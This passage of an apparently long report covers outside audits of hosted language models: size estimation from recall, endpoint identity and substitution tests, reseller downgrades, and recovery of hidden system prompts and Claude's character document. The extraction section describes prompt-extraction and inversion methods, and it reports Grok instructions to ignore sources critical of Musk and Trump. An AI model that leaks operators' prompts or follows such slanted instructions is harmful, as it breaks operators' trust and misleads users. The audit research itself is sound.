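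With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan didn't put much trust in this number either. They took the size of the change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices. Their results for Kimi K2.5 support this view. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, but the original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 0.68 trillion.

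Li accepted the criticism in a public reply and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed the work. Li also recalculated the estimate with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with different sets of open-weight models. The results for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of hosted models.

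The revised paper removes the penalty. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so no tier can go negative and the floor makes no difference. Li also repaired or replaced many of the questions. These changes produced the 4.7 trillion figure, but they didn't settle how to treat a wrong answer. The revised paper shows what happens if the penalty returns, with the floor in place:

| Points lost per wrong answer | R² for open-weight models | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
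|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 5.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 5.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 5.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 0.920 | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 is estimated to be four times as large as Opus 4.7 with no penalty for wrong answers, but slightly smaller with a penalty of two points. The penalty changes the comparison because GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when it doesn't know, while Opus 4.7 often declines to answer. The line fits the open-weight models about equally well with every penalty tested, so the fit can't show which penalty is right. Li chose zero because it leaves researchers the fewest settings to adjust.

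Scoring without a penalty also rewards luck. SmolLM2-360M, which has 0.36 billion parameters, scores 18% on tier 7, almost as much as GPT-5.5, presumably by guessing. Its estimated size is five times too large.

Three of Li's findings held up in all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks. Recall of rare facts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. At a given size, open-weight models released in 2026 recall no more of these facts than models from 2023, so the relationship still holds as training methods improve. By contrast, scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rise by about 2 points a month at a given size, so an estimate based on them would increasingly overstate the size of newer models.

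The third finding is that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicts its recall better than the number of parameters it uses per token does. In the revised paper, R² is 0.67 for total size and 0.41 for parameters used per token. Sturgeon and Chan point out that these values exaggerate the difference, because most of the models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters per token, which leaves little variation to fit. In the original data, the median prediction error was a factor of 1.49 for total size and 1.69 for parameters used per token.

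### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) estimates a model's size from its memory of famous texts rather than obscure facts. It uses 37 texts that appear many times in the training data of almost any large model, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The test gives a model a fragment such as "be or not to be that is the" and checks whether it predicts the next word. Larger models get more of these right. Because the texts are so common, differences between developers' training data should matter less.

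For each text, Nikolić takes fragments of six lengths between 4 and 24 words, at 100 random positions per length. The model receives each fragment in five differently worded prompts, and the fragment counts as a success if at least one reply is correct. Nikolić also measures accuracy on four obscure texts and subtracts it from each result to get a second version. A model's profile consists of 444 numbers (37 texts × 6 lengths × 2 versions). Collecting them takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens, whereas NightVision needs 200 billion tokens or more.

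To turn a profile into a size, Nikolić uses principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the 444 numbers that varies most from one model to another. If size is the main reason why profiles differ, this sum, z, should track it. Fitting a curve to 19 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) gives, in billions of parameters,

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Each additional unit of z multiplies the size by 1.86. R² is 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the model's actual size, so halving the prediction gives a cautious lower bound.

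A second test compares two models directly. It averages the difference in their accuracy within each text, then adds up the averages. If neither model were better, each text would be equally likely to favour either one, so Nikolić flips the signs of these averages at random and checks how often the sum is at least as large as the real one. If there were only five texts and one model led on all of them, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns would give so large a sum, a probability of 3%. Nikolić flips whole texts because results for different fragments of the same text aren't independent. Among the 19 dense models, the test was correct about 91% of the time when it identified one model as larger, and it found 87% of the true differences.

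The size of the largest dense model that the target beats is another lower bound, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two. For 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, all the bounds were below the sizes Nikolić lists, some far below. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters but a bound of 111 billion.

The tightest bound, 151 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is probably too high. Nikolić lists the model at 176 billion, which is 8 × 22, but its experts share attention layers, so the total should be lower. Microsoft made the model from Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. If WizardLM-2 8x22B is the same size, the method passed 15 of its 16 tests.

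Nikolić's results for hosted models can be set beside the sizes that Li's revised line gives for the same models with reasoning off:

| Hosted model | Score on Li's test | Size from Li's line | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 49 billion | 405 billion |

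The first three rows are compatible, and Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o lies between the two figures for that model. The equal bounds for OpenAI's models do not establish Nikolić's conclusion that the company has stopped making its models larger. The bound is 111 billion because that is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest dense model that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both clearly beat. MiMo-V2-Pro got the same bound, though it has nine times as many parameters as Command A.

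### What breaks the inference

In the last row, Nikolić's lower bound is eight times Li's estimate, probably because Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to answer many of Li's questions. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and answered 77% correctly. Sonnet 4 refused 85% and got essentially all the others right, so it may well have been able to answer many of the questions it refused. Li notes that nobody can confirm this from outside.

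The same weights can produce very different size estimates depending on whether reasoning is on. Turning it on lowers the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.1 trillion parameters to 225 billion, but raises the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, from 181 billion to 2.2 trillion. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model is small.

A hosted system might search the web before it answers instead of relying on memory, in which case a high score is not evidence about its parameters. Li argues that this isn't happening, since no model scored above 28% on tier 7, where a search would find many of the answers. This inference is reasonable for the systems Li tested, but an outsider would need to check each new one.

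Reasoning causes a similar problem for Nikolić's method, because a model that reasons before it answers may work out a word it hasn't memorised. Nikolić therefore tests models only with reasoning off, which rules out GPT-6 Astra.

Training data can push estimates in either direction. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has 300 billion and is estimated at 73 billion. Li's line describes the average open-weight model, so a model whose training data covers obscure facts unusually well can score far above it. Li's estimates therefore aren't true lower bounds, even though the argument from storage capacity is about a minimum size.

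Famous texts should reduce this problem, and Nikolić checked whether the same ones were easiest for different models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a ranking of only four obscure texts is bound to be noisy. A similar order across models also doesn't show that all developers used the texts equally often.

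Further training can make a model look much smaller without changing its number of parameters. Li's test estimates DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, at about 150 billion, and a fine-tune of it by the developer Nex AGI at 8 billion. The test estimates Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, two fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 22 and 58 billion. Nikolić's method estimated both Hermes models to within a factor of two of their true size, so their memory of famous texts seems to have survived better than their willingness or ability to answer factual questions. Nikolić restricts the method to general-purpose models, however, because heavy specialisation, in programming for instance, can also erase memorised literary text.

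Li left some open-weight models out of the fit because they refused too often or because later training had damaged their recall. This makes the line more accurate for ordinary models. But nobody can confidently apply the same filter to hosted models, because the clearest sign of a wrong estimate is that it contradicts the model's known size, and the sizes of hosted models usually aren't public.

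Li's formula puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, three times the size of the largest model in the fit. In that fit, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2 series have at least 1 trillion. A line fitted only to mixture-of-experts models gives 5.5 trillion for GPT-5.5. The prediction interval measures how far models of known size scatter around the line, so it doesn't account for the line bending at larger sizes. The line probably does bend, because GPT-5.5 already answers at least 95% of the questions in the first five tiers, and a larger model can improve much only on the last two. If so, the formula will underestimate later, larger models.

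Nikolić's method runs out of reference models at an even smaller size. The largest dense ones have 405 billion parameters, so the pairwise test cannot give a higher bound. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all get this maximum. The bound of 433 billion for Opus 4.6 is half of the fitted curve's prediction of 866 billion, which is more than twice the size of any model used to fit the curve. Every open-weight model above 405 billion parameters in the two papers is a mixture-of-experts model, so a larger dense model may not be available for comparison for a long time.

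## Checking which model answers and whether it has changed

An outsider may want to check that a hosted model is the one advertised and that it hasn't changed. A provider can save money by compressing the model's weights or by sending some requests to a cheaper model under the same name.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer says very little about which model produced it or whether that model has changed, because the software draws tokens at random. Even the logprobs vary slightly between identical requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order of additions can change with the number of requests in a batch and from one machine to another. If a token's logprob is −1.41 today and −1.43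 tomorrow, the model may not have changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore treated the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects one set of answers from a reference and another from the endpoint. The reference can be a copy of an open-weight model that the auditor runs, or the same endpoint on an earlier date. The hypothesis under test is that both produce the same distribution of answers:

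P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Here P is the reference's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and Q is the endpoint's. To measure how far apart the two sets are, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

The similarity of two answers depends on how many positions contain the same token. Suppose every answer is one token long, and the reference answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

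Random variation makes the measured MMD differ from zero even for identical models. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If it is below a chosen level, such as 5%, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ. The test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference.

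Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power was 77% for models with watermarked output or quantized weights (stored at lower precision). It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

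In summer 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Honest providers may run a model at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions. It flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed the test with every set of prompts. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

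Perplexity may still have been serving the original weights. Its answers were less varied than the reference's, and a lower temperature could have caused that. The distance is also a rough guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, it explained 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints.

### Tracking an endpoint with the letter "x"

One of these tests uses about 49,000 tokens, which adds up if an auditor wants to check hundreds of endpoints every hour. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method for APIs that return logprobs. It sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token of output and records the logprobs of the most probable tokens. After several requests in each of two periods, the auditor averages each token's logprob and calculates

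S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest logprob in that response's list. For example, if three tokens average −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 on Monday and −0.44, −1.33 and −2.40 on Tuesday, the differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.01, so S = 0.04. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary noise could explain that value.

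A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most modifications affect weights throughout the model and so shift its predictions even for unrelated prompts. A 33-token prompt improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, and in others they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. The table compares logprob tracking with two other methods. The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for one round of prompts per hour at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

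| Method | Basis of comparison | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing | Continuations of 25 passages | 0.670 | $146 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

Logprob tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price, since the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. However, it was far better at detecting the smallest changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for Model Equality Testing. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA fine-tuning, where one step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

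Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of the real changes, so they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI changed nothing, because S reaches 1.0 only when token probabilities shift by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A few steps of fine-tuning would normally shift them much less.

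The monitoring can't show what caused a change, because new chips, different software, a new system prompt and further training can all shift the logprobs. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The size of a shift does not show whether users would notice it. In one case at the provider Chutes, the listed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the team attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer. The method can also miss changes that matter, such as a setting that shortens answers without affecting their first token. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to run broader tests of the model's behaviour.

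### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Many APIs return only text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies the models behind such APIs by asking for things like a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours different answers. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

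The full test consists of ten such questions, including a letter, a colour, a city and a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner put each of the 40 resulting prompts to 165 models, usually 30 times at a temperature of 1. The fingerprint is the set of 40 answer distributions. To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each prompt and averages the results:

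JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2, where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Suppose model A answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Model B always answers 42, so its entropy is 0. Their average distribution gives 42 a probability of 75% and 37 a probability of 25%, and its entropy is 0.81. The divergence is 0.81 − (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.31. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

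Bruckner's measurements show what typical distances look like:

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers (median) | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers (median) | 0.227 |
| Two different models (median) | 0.463 |
| GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.2 3B from Cloudflare and from Parasail | 0.716 |

An auditor accepts an endpoint's claimed identity if the endpoint's distance from a trusted reference is below some threshold. A stricter threshold catches more impostors but rejects more genuine endpoints. The two error rates are equal at 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 10.6% with eight prompts chosen at random, and 23.3% with one. The census of 326,047 answers cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

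An error rate of 7.3% is too high for a single failed test to count as proof. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. The test would catch about 46 of them but also flag 69 of the 950 correct ones, so 60% of its alarms would be false. The share of false alarms could be higher in practice, because Bruckner calculated the error rate by comparing two halves of the same model's answers, and a provider's own software and settings add to the distance between answers. Of 34 pairs in which two providers served the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

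The method needs a direct answer, so Bruckner left out models whose reasoning can't be switched off. Bruckner also excluded some other popular endpoints that used 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer but showed no reasoning, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had reasoned first.

Ordinary writing can also help identify a model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to decide which of eight models from different families had written a response. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after the team had paraphrased the responses, cropped their beginnings and ends, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, compared with 50%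 for guessing. A single response can therefore suggest a model's family, but it is poor evidence of the exact version.

### When only some answers come from another model

If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the overall distribution of answers changes very little. Honest providers also differ in temperature, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, and they often don't document these settings. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup may wrongly accuse an honest provider of substitution, but allowing for every legitimate setup makes real substitution harder to detect.

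Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write under any ordinary settings. The auditor has to run that model locally, so the method works only for open-weight models. The endpoint itself needs to return only text. Each response gets a score:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

For token t of the response, sₜ is the surprisal, the negative of the logprob the local model gives the token. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point under the local model's probabilities. If the local model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, the one-word response "Canberra" scores −0.7 and "Melbourne" scores 2.4.

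A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its responses together. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. Responses from another model are more likely to score that high because they contain words to which the advertised model gives a low probability at any temperature.

To set a limit on such responses, the auditor generates honest answers under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and finds, for each setup, the count that no more than 5% of honest audits exceed. The highest of these counts is the limit. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it was 5 out of 200.

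Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 ordinary endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and found a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. They simulated cheating by replacing 10% of the advertised model's answers with those of other models. With 200 requests, the probability of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. The team compared the method with Model Equality Testing in two settings. Once Model Equality Testing had to allow for the same range of honest setups, it detected none of this substitution in either setting. A 200-request audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

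The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. When a third-party provider served it, the probability of detection was 33% for short answers and 69% for long ones. When the long answers came from the developer's own platform, the probability never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution.

A failed audit doesn't prove substitution either. One provider openly adds its own system prompt to requests for Qwen3.8-27B, and its endpoint failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The result also depends on which setups the auditor counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalties for repeated words, the developer's own endpoint failed 27% of the short-answer audits.

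### What resellers deliver

The risk of substitution is greatest where customers can't see which company runs the model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, including China, and resellers have responded by offering cheaper or unrestricted access to what they say are the same models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them.

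The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025. It used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model:

| Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 |
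| The non-reasoning version of the advertised reasoning model | 2 |
| An earlier version of the advertised model | 1 |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 |

The first two rows are consistent with cost-cutting. Cost-cutting is a less likely explanation for the last row, since a reseller would gain little by answering requests for GPT-5 mini with the more expensive GPT-5. LLMmap may have confused some closely related models, although it was right 96% of the time on six test endpoints where the team knew which model was answering.

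Even a fingerprint match with a much cheaper model can be misleading. At two resellers, the closest match for GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet the resellers' endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition where Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3%. Their answers were also much further from the matching database entry (distances of 21 and 24) than the official GPT-5's answers were from theirs (13). The endpoints differed from the official one in some way, but they were unlikely to be serving GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about identity but does not prove it.

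LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. Checking a model's identity therefore doesn't replace testing what it can do. A dishonest provider can also imitate a model's fingerprint, so passing the check doesn't prove that the model is genuine.

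These differences can also distort safety research. On one set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API but only 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. A researcher using a reseller would have concluded the model was safer than it is. Paying more doesn't solve the problem, since a reseller's price didn't predict how much accuracy fell.

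### Relabelled and anonymous models

Fingerprints can also suggest that a model sold under one name is based on another. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B. That is almost exactly the median distance between two halves of a single model's answers. Cogito v2.1, whose developer says it started from DeepSeek V3, was at a distance of 0.27 to 0.31 from the nearest DeepSeek models. Palmyra X5 therefore looks like Qwen3 with little or no further training. Bruckner didn't contact vendors before publishing, and the paper contains no explanation from Writer.

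Further training can also hide a model's origin. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's one-word answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

Shared mistakes can also suggest that two models are related. Unrelated models may both correctly name Oslo as the capital of Norway, but they are less likely to give the same wrong founding year for an obscure museum, because there are hundreds of plausible years. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that were also used to estimate model size. A rate of at least 0.30 indicated a shared base model, and a rate below 0.10 indicated separate training. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 is a further-trained version of Opus 4, but Opus 4.7 is not a further-trained version of Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1 also appears to be a separately trained model, despite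 its name.

These conclusions about hosted models rest on indirect evidence. A model trained on another's answers may pick up its mistakes without sharing its weights. The method also yields less evidence when models decline to guess. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer at least 89% of the time when they didn't know an obscure fact, while Claude models did so 11% of the time on average. For open-weight models, comparing the weights gives firmer evidence of ancestry.

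Identifying an unreleased model is harder still, because no database contains its fingerprint. In August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing said that its developer chose to remain anonymous during the preview. Other developers began comparing its tokenizer, error messages and writing habits with those of known models. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (极客公园, 2026) reports that the most popular guess was a model from the GLM series, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes an analysis of the tokenizer that pointed to Microsoft instead. A tokenizer is weak evidence, because a company can reuse another model's tokenizer without reusing its weights.

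As of 24 August, no company had claimed Ox Alpha. OpenRouter's listings for three earlier anonymous models now include their confirmed identities. Pony Alpha was an early version of Z.ai's GLM-5, Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and Elephant Alpha was Ling-2.6-flash from the Chinese company Ant.

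## Recovering hidden instructions and training text from hosted models

A hosted model's answers depend partly on text that users don't see, such as the operator's instructions and the documents the developer trained it on. Outsiders have recovered some of this text, in a few cases almost word for word, but it is hard to tell a genuine copy from plausible text that the model made up.

### System prompts in answers and network traffic

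A model receives its system prompt in the same sequence of tokens as the user's message, so it can repeat the prompt like any other text in the conversation. Operators often tell it not to, with limited success. The tests in *Just Ask* (2026) recovered a prompt from 85% of the models at the first attempt. Recovery gets worse as prompts become longer and more structured, according to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026).

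A model can also make up a convincing system prompt. Researchers usually check for this by asking for the prompt in several separate conversations and comparing the answers. Suppose a model is inventing a 200-token passage and has a 95% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each token. The whole passage would match with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. A model that is copying its actual prompt gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, so even long passages come out the same each time.

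Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence that a recovered text is real when the temperature is zero, because invented text repeats too. It is also weak evidence for short answers, because a model may give the same one every time, as the tests with random numbers showed. Agreement also doesn't show where a text came from, since a model can reproduce a document from its training as consistently as one from its prompt.

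A recovered prompt can be checked more reliably when the original has been published. *Just Ask* compared its recovered prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast with the one xAI had released and found a semantic similarity of 0.89. The recovered version had the right structure, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and details of xAI's subscriptions. But the score measures closeness in meaning, so a version missing one important line could still score highly.

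A coding agent that runs on the user's computer may assemble its system prompt there and send it to the provider with each request. The user can then read the prompt directly in the program's files or in the traffic leaving the machine. *Just Ask* used the files of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check what the model had repeated. Text found this way is an exact copy of what the program sends, so outsiders don't need to compare samples. But the provider's servers may add more instructions when the request arrives. The method also reveals little about an ordinary web chat, where the browser typically sends only the user's message and the server adds the rest.

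Volunteers collect recovered prompts in public repositories. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) merged four of these collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the text was operating instructions, and much less of it was about values or refusals. A comparison with prompts that vendors had published themselves supported this finding.

A few lines of a hidden prompt can explain much of a model's behaviour, as three altered Grok prompts showed in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which explained why Grok left both men out of its answers about misinformation. In May, an altered prompt led Grok to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts on X, and xAI then started publishing Grok's prompts. In July, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI said that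 an update had brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend.

A fault in the weights wouldn't explain why the behaviour appeared suddenly and stopped after xAI corrected the instructions. The weights still matter, because a differently trained model might never have mentioned Hitler when given the July instructions. If the same model is available through an API, an outsider can test a suspect line in the instructions by sending the same questions with and without it.

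### Inferring a prompt from probabilities

A system prompt also affects the probabilities of words that the model doesn't write. An instruction to answer in French, for example, makes "Bonjour" more likely even if the answer starts with another word. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* how much information about a prompt these probabilities preserve. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, and the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the passage still changed slightly. Much of the change was in very unlikely tokens.

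The team then trained a second, smaller language model on about 2.3 million prompts to work backwards from the probabilities to the prompt. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 32,000 probabilities. The method takes their logarithms, cuts the list into 42 pieces and converts each piece into a vector that the smaller model can take as input.

It recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and 23% for the chat version of Llama 2. Many of the others were close, but names were often wrong. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A reconstruction can therefore show the right kind of instruction but miss important details, such as the name of a person to protect or a source to ignore.

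The method worked less well outside these conditions. It exactly recovered only between 6% and 11% of prompts from two other collections. The experiments covered prompts of up to 64 tokens, whereas commercial system prompts can be thousands of tokens long. The method also performed poorly unless it had almost the entire list of probabilities, and a version trained on text output alone recovered no prompts exactly.

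*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from several successive tokens. Its method can compress each full list of probabilities without losing information because of the same bottleneck that reveals a model's width. The method also worked well on hidden system messages.

Since the largest providers now return few logprobs or none, these methods mainly show what an API that returned all logprobs would reveal. For text-only APIs, *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) infers a system prompt from several answers. The inferred prompt would explain the answers, but other prompts might explain them equally well.

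### The document behind Claude's character

In late 2025, while trying to extract the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss recovered a document describing the values and character that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account. The model's response included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only change was one dropped parenthesis. This consistency suggested that the model had not invented the section, as earlier Claude models had tended to do at the start of their system prompts. The full document was about 14,000 tokens long.

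The repetition was good evidence that the text was fixed, but not that it came from the system prompt, which the model's output had given as its source. In early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts. The output was therefore wrong about the source. Askell added that the recovered versions weren't always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful".

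Anthropic published a constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It has over 35,000 tokens, as Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution*, or about two and a half times as many as the recovered document. Two Anthropic employees, Zac and Drake, in a post also titled *Claude's new constitution*, wrote that it contains almost all of the earlier document's content. The opening pages of the two texts can be compared directly:

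| Subject | Recovered text | *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| Building a technology it considers dangerous | "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
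| A cause of unsafe behaviour | "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |

Both texts then explain the bet in the same 28 words. The match leaves little doubt about the recovered document's substance, but the differences don't measure its accuracy, because Anthropic was still revising the document. A changed phrase could be an edit or the model's mistake. In *Personal thoughts on Opus 4.5's soul document*, Weiss (2026) hesitated to comment on particular phrases for this reason.

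The document also describes Anthropic's aims, which its training may not have fully achieved. In the constitution's preface, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals set out there. A developer may also have used such a document even if its model fails to recite it.

### Books that models can recite

Memorised text can give a rough measure of a model's size and evidence of what the developer trained it on. A model has memorised a passage if the passage is stored in its weights, and researchers call it extraction when the model reproduces the passage. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

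The standard test takes 100 tokens of a known text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. An outsider with the weights can calculate the probability of this without generating anything:

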